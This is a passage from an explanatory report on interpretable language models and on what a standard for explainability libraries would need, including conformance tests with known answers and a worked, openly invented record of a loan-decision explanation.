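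The table can't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the other models had different data and more training. To measure that, the team trained smaller models with and without the concept module and found that the module only slightly changed how quickly models improve with more computation. However, the module makes up about 89% of the weights in their smallest concept model and 4% in Steerling, which distorts the trend. The largest of these runs also used only about 1/250 of Steerling's computation. The evidence suggests that the performance loss from the module doesn't grow with size, but nobody has measured it directly at 8 billion weights.

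### Do the labels fit?

Madsen and colleagues showed people only the words most typical of a concept. In 55% of 303 responses, people found a recognisable idea in the words, and in 17% they found them incoherent or noisy. In a second round, people rated names for 34 of the concepts on a five-point scale, excluding any names they had written themselves. The library's labels averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for the label of a similar concept. The labels therefore describe the marked passages fairly well, but the study doesn't show that the model uses the concepts in the same sense.

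The team looked up which tokens each concept makes more likely and had a language model rate how well those tokens fit the concept's label. The final model averaged 3.81 out of 5, where 4 means that most tokens fit. That is decent, but an auditor who relies on a single concept still has to check that concept's label.

A concept can also encode information that its label doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that encodes gender as well. Its contribution would be calculated correctly, and its top tokens might all be about sport, but the explanation would omit gender, which matters most to someone investigating discrimination.

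Steering offers another check, since strengthening a concept should make the model write about it. This worked poorly after the main training run. About a third of the concepts tested never became active at any strength, and steering made the text less fluent. The team then trained the model to produce a concept's typical words when steered towards it. This raised a combined score for relevance and fluency from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, about what the earlier version had achieved when prompted to write about the concept. But a model trained this way may produce those words when steered even if the concept plays a different role in its ordinary answers.

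### What the concept scores leave out

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 89% of the logits' total magnitude in the final model. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, which make up three-quarters of all concepts. In the "publisher" example, concepts contribute 4.5 of the 5 points, or 90%. The share would still be 90% if named concepts contributed 0.5 points and unnamed ones 4, but a reader would then understand very little of the prediction. Removing the remainder would have raised the share to 100%, but in the team's tests this harmed the model's performance too much.

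Steerling's concept module also comes after all the other layers, so its list of concepts explains only the last stage of each prediction. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the list might show that a concept for American state capitals contributed strongly to "Austin", but it wouldn't show whether the earlier layers had gone from Dallas to Texas first. In longer reasoning, each token gets its own list, and no list shows how a mistake in step two led to the conclusion in step nine. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

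### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI researchers tried to make the layers themselves readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing accuracy. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and attention copies that information to the end of the string.

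Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did, even with the full network running. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers had not used these inputs to find the explanation, so the successful prediction is much stronger evidence than a plausible label.

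Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the best models. Interpreting each of the three circuits they studied closely also took a researcher about a day. As a possible way to avoid the extra computation, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate activations between them. Changing the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark then changed the ordinary model's output too, but they tried this method on only two tasks.

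A circuit explains one task, but each of its weights may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters in any text. They switched off one weight, recorded where the predictions changed and had a language model write rules describing those places. They then tested the best rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied.

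Suppose switching off a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should recover little of the effect. Otherwise, the rule has missed places where the weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a recovery of at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

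| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the working weights still have no reliable rule, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Drori's 2026 model has a sparse core and an ordinary output stage. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, this design loses less ability than making the whole model sparse, but these are still small models that write simple stories.

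### Putting a readable model in charge

Leonelli proposes leaving the language model opaque but not using it to make the decision. In the design, called Glassbox, experts first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of the relevant facts with probabilities for how each depends on the others. For a benefit claim, the facts might be employment, income, residence and contributions. The language model reads the applicant's documents and suggests a value for each fact, and the Bayesian network calculates the probability that the applicant is eligible.

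The network treats the language model's reading as evidence that may be wrong, and updates the odds of each fact:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{reading if the fact is true})}{P(\text{reading if it is false})}$$

Suppose the rest of the file makes it only 10% likely that an applicant has no income, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the language model reports no income, and it is nine times as likely to do so when the applicant has none as when they have some, the odds become even. The system can then have the model reread the bank statements instead of accepting its first answer. An applicant who disputes the result can challenge a particular fact or link in the diagram.

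Leonelli has not built this system or tested it on real cases. The paper follows one invented applicant through the process, using illustrative probabilities. It lists unsolved problems, including how to turn a language model's output into the ratio in the formula and when to stop asking the model to look again. The most serious problem is that the language model may misread the evidence. If it misses the sentence that proves an applicant's contributions, the Bayesian network will produce an orderly record of a wrong decision, and Leonelli warns that officials may trust the record more because of how orderly it looks.

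The proposal is most convincing where the law already lists the conditions for a decision, because experts can then write them down and argue about them openly. It is much less useful for tasks such as writing software, where nobody can list all the relevant facts in advance.

### What is left for a library

Unlike a scorecard, the readable language models still need explainability libraries. Steerling outputs its concept contributions as it runs, but its developers use integrated gradients to trace an answer to the prompt. Their one improvement is to use a mask as the baseline. Steerling was trained to fill in masked tokens, so a mask represents a missing word in a form the model was trained on, unlike the row of zeros that libraries often use. Researchers still have to patch activations in the earlier layers to find out why a concept became active, and the unnamed concepts need labels,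 as sparse autoencoder features do.

Steerling also retrieves training passages that resemble its answer, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those passages caused the answer. Someone who wants to know which training documents made the model give a wrong date would still need a tool such as Bergson. In a Glassbox system, an attribution could show which words in an applicant's file led the language model to record the applicant as unemployed, though an official could often check the recorded status faster by reading the file.

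Readable models could also help test the libraries. Someone who knows all nine connections in the quotation-mark circuit can check whether a circuit-finding method recovers them. This circuit developed as the model learned to predict code, rather than being planted by researchers as a test, although the training forced most of the weights and activations to be zero.

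## What would a standard for explainability libraries have to specify?

Standards bodies have published several documents on explainable AI, but none appears to set a numerical test that an explainability library has to pass. The documents mostly help organisations choose between methods and describe what they chose.

### What standards bodies have published

The main international document is TS 6254, published in September 2025 by two global standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers what ten groups, from developers to regulators, might want from an explanation, and eight stages in a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. It also sorts explanation methods by properties such as audience, scope and form. Its stated purpose is to give guidance. It has a clause on evaluating explanations but none on conformance tests, in which software must produce a known correct result to claim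 that it follows a standard.

A draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025 includes an annex on concerns and limitations, which covers confirmation bias, over-interpretation and explanations that are too persuasive. But the draft defines an explanation broadly enough to include unfaithful ones. An explanation may express a rationale, which identifies something that affected the decision, or a justification, which is enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part in it. If a short credit history would have been enough to refuse Bob, the bank could give it as a justification even though the model refused him because of his postcode.

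The engineering association IEEE has one finished document, 2894-2024, and one unfinished one. The finished document is a guide to the architecture of explainable AI systems. According to IEEE (2024), it covers the types of method, the situations that suit each and ways to evaluate performance. As an IEEE guide, it offers advice but imposes no requirements.

P2976, the unfinished IEEE standard, is supposed to impose requirements for explainability. IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), which authorised the project, forecast about 20 active participants and a finished text by July 2024. The standard would define when a system counts as partially or fully explainable and include XML schemas, machine-readable templates that help one program read another's files. The authorisation ran to the end of 2025, but in October of that year an IEEE committee recommended extending it to 31 December 2027 (IEEE,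 2025). The current project page, IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists P2976 as active under this new title. Its description no longer mentions XML schemas, so the project may have dropped the part that would have helped libraries most.

In Europe, harmonised standards have the most legal weight. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. The European Commission requested such standards in 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one has been published so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems, so it deals with how a company organises its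 work. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models.

A European draft on human oversight comes closer to covering explanation software. The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a clause of less than two pages on interpreting outputs and the tools for doing so, which also covers help and training for the people who oversee a system. Another clause covers testing for automation bias. The telecommunications body ETSI has a specification with evidence requirements for "explicability". It also covers precision and recall, but these normally measure how accurate a model's predictions are, not whether an explanation of them is faithful.

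### Seven requirements

A standard for libraries could start from failures that have already happened or that researchers have shown to be possible:

| Failure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Libraries use different names for the same place in a model | Uniform hook points, each with a definition |
| A new version of TransformerLens gave different activations by default | Exact definitions of methods, with all default settings declared |
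| Two libraries' integrated gradients disagreed, and nobody could tell which was right | Conformance tests on reference models with known answers |
| Feature labels scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones | Faithfulness checks against simple baselines, such as a random network |
| Autoencoders trained with different seeds found different features | A report of how much the result varies between seeds |
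| A bank can choose the baseline that gives the most convenient reason | A portable record of each explanation and its settings |
| People read an explanation of one decision as a prediction about others | A statement of what the output does not show |

Several libraries have already standardised hook points, but each uses its own names. The residual stream after a layer is `layers_output` in nnterp, `hook_out` in TransformerLens 3.0 and `resid_post` in interp-engine. TransformerLens has also changed its own names. The old ones still work as aliases, but Larson may remove them in version 4 because they take effort to maintain. A standard could let each library keep its names and publish a table that translates between them, with an exact definition of the numbers at each point.

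Those definitions have to allow for models with a different structure. Some recent models have several parallel residual streams, which Lin says interp-engine supports, so "the residual stream after layer 5" could mean more than one list of numbers. If a model has no equivalent of a hook point, the library should return an error rather than the nearest substitute, which a user could easily mistake for the real thing.

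A standard has to define a method by more than its name and number of steps. For example, integrated gradients should give a score of 1 for the function $F(x) = x^2$ with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. With 50 steps, a library gets 0.98 if it measures the gradient at the start of each step, 1.02 at the end and exactly 1 in the middle. These differences are far too small to explain the mismatch over heart recordings. But unless the standard specifies where to measure the gradient or allows a margin of error, two libraries could both follow it and still give different results. Differences in settings already limit comparisons between libraries. Peter and colleagues could test only five methods across libraries, partly because other methods took different parameters in each one.

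### Tests with known answers

The best reference models for a conformance test are so small that anyone can work out the right explanation by hand. Several of the invented models used earlier would do:

| Test | Correct result | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for "not very good" in the sentiment model | −0.517, +0.083 and +0.233 | Wrong weights for the subsets of words |
| Integrated gradients for a model that outputs the smaller of its inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero | 1 and 0 | A wrong path from baseline to input |
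| Integrated gradients for a scorecard with one point per £1,000, at an income of £30,000 | +30 with a baseline of £0, −10 with £40,000 | Ignoring the user's baseline |
| Activations for ten prompts, run together and then one at a time | The same, apart from rounding | Mixing up or losing prompts |
| Activations from a model on one processor and then split over two | The same, apart from rounding | Reading a partial result |

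For methods that use random sampling, the test needs a tolerance that depends on the number of samples $n$. A reasonable choice is

$$\text{tolerance} = \frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a word's contribution from one order to the next. For "good" in the sentiment model, $\sigma$ is about 0.41. The tolerance is therefore 0.12 with 100 random orders and 0.012 with 10,000, and a correct library would stay within it about 99.7% of the time. Occlusion gives "good" a score of −0.1, which is 0.33 away from the correct Shapley value. Even 100 orders would be enough to catch a library that had confused the two methods.

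These tests check only the code, so each explanation of a real model would also need a faithfulness check. A deletion score means little unless it is compared with the score for deleting the same number of words at random. Repeating the explanation on a copy of the model with random weights would provide a second comparison.

The faithfulness measures need conformance tests of their own. Peter and colleagues cite earlier work which found that different implementations of the same measure could give substantially different scores. They did not find this problem, but only one measure was available in two of their libraries. Reference data are also scarce. Only two of the six libraries they reviewed include datasets with known answers, and all of those datasets are artificial.

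### A record of one explanation

The lender, model and figures in the illustrative record below are all invented. A language model reads Bob's loan application and answers "approve" or "refuse". The checksums are short codes that software calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file changes its code.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-8B, version 2.1, checksum 9f2c…e41a |
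| Input | Bob's application, divided into 20 phrases, checksum 51bd…07c3 |
| Library | ExampleXAI 3.2.1, with a file of all settings |
| Method | Shapley values, estimated from random orders |
| Target output | Logit of "refuse" minus logit of "approve", at the first token of the answer |
| Baseline | The same application with all 20 phrases masked |
| Masking rule | Replace the whole phrase with "not stated" |
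| Sample count | 200 orders, about 4,000 model runs |
| Random seed | 17 |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit, on one H100 processor |
| Target for the full application and for the baseline | +2.4 and −0.6 |
| Scores | Credit history of 14 months +1.3, postcode +0.9, income of £30,000 +0.6, no late payments −0.4, the other 16 phrases +0.6 in total |
| Variation | Standard error of about 0.07 per phrase. Five seeds gave the same top three. Postcode comes first if the baseline is an applicant who just passed |
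| Tests passed | Conformance suite 1.2. Masking the top three phrases lowers the target by 2.6, compared with 0.5 for three random phrases. Rank correlation with the scores from a random-weight copy is 0.04 |
| Limits | Explains this answer only. Does not predict decisions about other applicants, show how the model combined the phrases, or show that the lender may lawfully use postcodes |

Suppose Bob takes the lender to court, and the court appoints an expert to check the record. The expert could work in this order:

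1. Calculate the checksums of the model and the application. If either differs, the expert has the wrong file, and there is no point in going on.
2. Run the model on the full application and on the fully masked one. The results should be +2.4 and −0.6. These two runs check the target, the baseline and the masking rule before the expert spends 4,000 runs on the scores.
3. Repeat the calculation with the same library version, settings and seed. The scores should match apart from rounding, which would show that the lender reported what the library produced.
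4. Repeat it with a new seed, and then with another library. The scores will now differ by chance, and the expert has to decide whether they differ too much.

For the last step, the expert can use the record's standard error to judge whether a gap between the two libraries is larger than chance would explain. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.07$, or about 0.1, so a gap of more than 0.2 will occur by chance for about one phrase in 20. This application has 20 phrases, so about one such gap is expected even if both libraries are working correctly. A gap of more than 0.3 on any phrase is a better reason to suspect a fault. If the second library gave the credit history only +0.4, the expert could run the conformance tests on both libraries to find out which one was wrong.

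Adding up the scores would be a poor check here, because the changes in every random order add up to the full difference of 3.0. The total would be right even if the lender had used a single order and the individual scores were mostly noise.

The expert can also use the record to try comparisons the lender did not choose, such as another baseline or masking rule. This matters more to Bob than exact reproduction, because a lender can pick a convenient baseline and document it perfectly. The expert can already see from the entry on variation that Bob's postcode ranks first under a different comparison.

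If the lender used a closed model, it could record only the date and the vendor's name for the model, and the expert could not complete the first step. The record should then state that nobody outside the vendor can reproduce the result. Privacy is less of an obstacle. Bob's application contains personal data, but the lender could publish the checksum and give the text only to the expert.

A record like this could be attached to the logs that the AI Act will require. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for AI system logging, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, includes a common information model for logged events. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the draft had reached its last stage before publication.

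### Weak methods, empty certificates and delay

A standard could keep methods in use after researchers abandon them. If a committee had decided in 2024 that accurate labels were enough to validate the features of a sparse autoencoder, companies would have gone on passing that test after Heap and colleagues discredited it in 2025. They might also have resisted a harder test.

Version numbers would reduce this risk. The record above names conformance suite 1.2, so if version 1.3 drops a test that turned out to be unreliable, readers can see which older explanations depended on it. Evidence like Chanin's audit of sparse autoencoder benchmarks, which recommended abandoning two measures, should lead to a new version.

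Standardising records before methods would also help. People who disagree about whether SHAP or integrated gradients explains better can still agree that a report should name the baseline. Such an agreement can be short, as Sarpong and Commey's checklist for attributions shows. But even a record format depends on assumptions about the methods it covers. A field for the masking rule would not apply to a tool that describes activations in sentences, so the format would need a short common core and separate fields for each family of methods.

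A certificate could also go to a system that only appears explainable. Under P2976's plan to classify whole systems as partially or fully explainable, a bank could advertise a "fully explainable" system and still send Bob a letter he can't use. A narrower certificate, such as "This version calculates integrated gradients correctly on the reference models", would be harder to abuse because anyone can check the claim and it doesn't suggest that the bank's decisions are fair.

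Developers might still write software that passes the published tests and fails elsewhere. The testing body could prevent this by generating new reference models after a developer submits the software. For a model with ten inputs, calculating the exact Shapley values takes only 1,024 runs, so the body could use hundreds of such models.

The objection about speed has the most evidence. IEEE authorised P2976 in February 2021, before TransformerLens existed. TransformerLens has since reached its third major version, and P2976 is still unfinished. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials attributed the European delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of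 experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts.

Small groups work faster, but outsiders have less chance to influence them. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If mainly vendors and banks write an explainability standard's rules on baselines, they may not choose the comparisons that refused applicants would want.

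A standard could avoid much of the delay by keeping the parts that change quickly out of the formal document. That document would define the record and the rules for adding or retiring a test. The tests and the table of hook-point names would sit in a public software repository. Maintainers could then update them for a new architecture, such as one that replaces attention, without reconvening a committee.

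### Who would maintain it?

This plan depends on maintainers, and there are few of them. TransformerLens changed hands in February 2026, when its maintainer, Bryce, needed to step back. Larson, a software engineer whom Bryce had introduced to the project, became primary maintainer and completed version 3.0. The handover went well, but it depended on Bryce knowing someone willing to do the work. Larson relies on contributors to fix bugs and add models, and invites users to book a call about critical problems.

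Other projects stop being updated. Peter and colleagues searched GitHub in December 2025 and found 589 candidate projects. Removing those with almost no sign of outside users left 115. Only six met all the criteria for the review, and one of those had not changed since October 2023.

Libraries also depend on one another. Quantus takes all 26 of its explanation methods from other packages, including Captum and Zennit. Another of the six libraries is a wrapper around Captum, and a third uses Captum's integrated gradients. A mistake in Captum could therefore affect several libraries. If Captum's developers stopped maintaining it, the other projects would have to repair or replace it. A standard that requires two independent implementations of each method would protect users better than one that counts the libraries offering it.

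Lin expects to keep interp-engine up to date because Neuronpedia's website runs on it, and plans to repeat the comparisons with other libraries from time to time. That is a sensible reason to trust the project for now, but a court cannot be sure the software will still run in ten years, when someone may need to reproduce an old explanation. An archive would have to keep the library, its dependencies and the model together.

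Peter and colleagues call for a standardised, community-driven initiative and point to Galaxy, a publicly funded platform for reproducible data analysis in biology. Conformance tests could be funded and maintained in the same way. The small reference models need very little computing power, so most of the money would pay for staff to review new tests, investigate disagreements between libraries and keep old versions available. The price of the standard's text also matters, because volunteers may not want to pay the 204 Swiss francs that ISO/IEC (2025) charges for TS 6254, even though a bank could easily afford it.

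AI can do some of the work. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft the adapter for a new architecture, and Neuronpedia built interp-engine with AI assistance. Independent checks become more important as more code is written automatically. TransformerLens already compares each adapter's outputs with those of the original model and publishes the results, so a standard could adopt that practice without requiring anything new from TransformerLens's maintainers.

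The organisation that relies on an explanation should carry out the more expensive duties. Repeating Bob's attribution with five seeds takes about 20,000 model runs, or just over three minutes at 100 runs a second. Training five copies of a sparse autoencoder at 12 hours each takes 60 hours on one graphics processor. A bank can pay for either if it wants to use the result in court. If the law instead made volunteers responsible for every use of their free software, many would probably stop publishing it.
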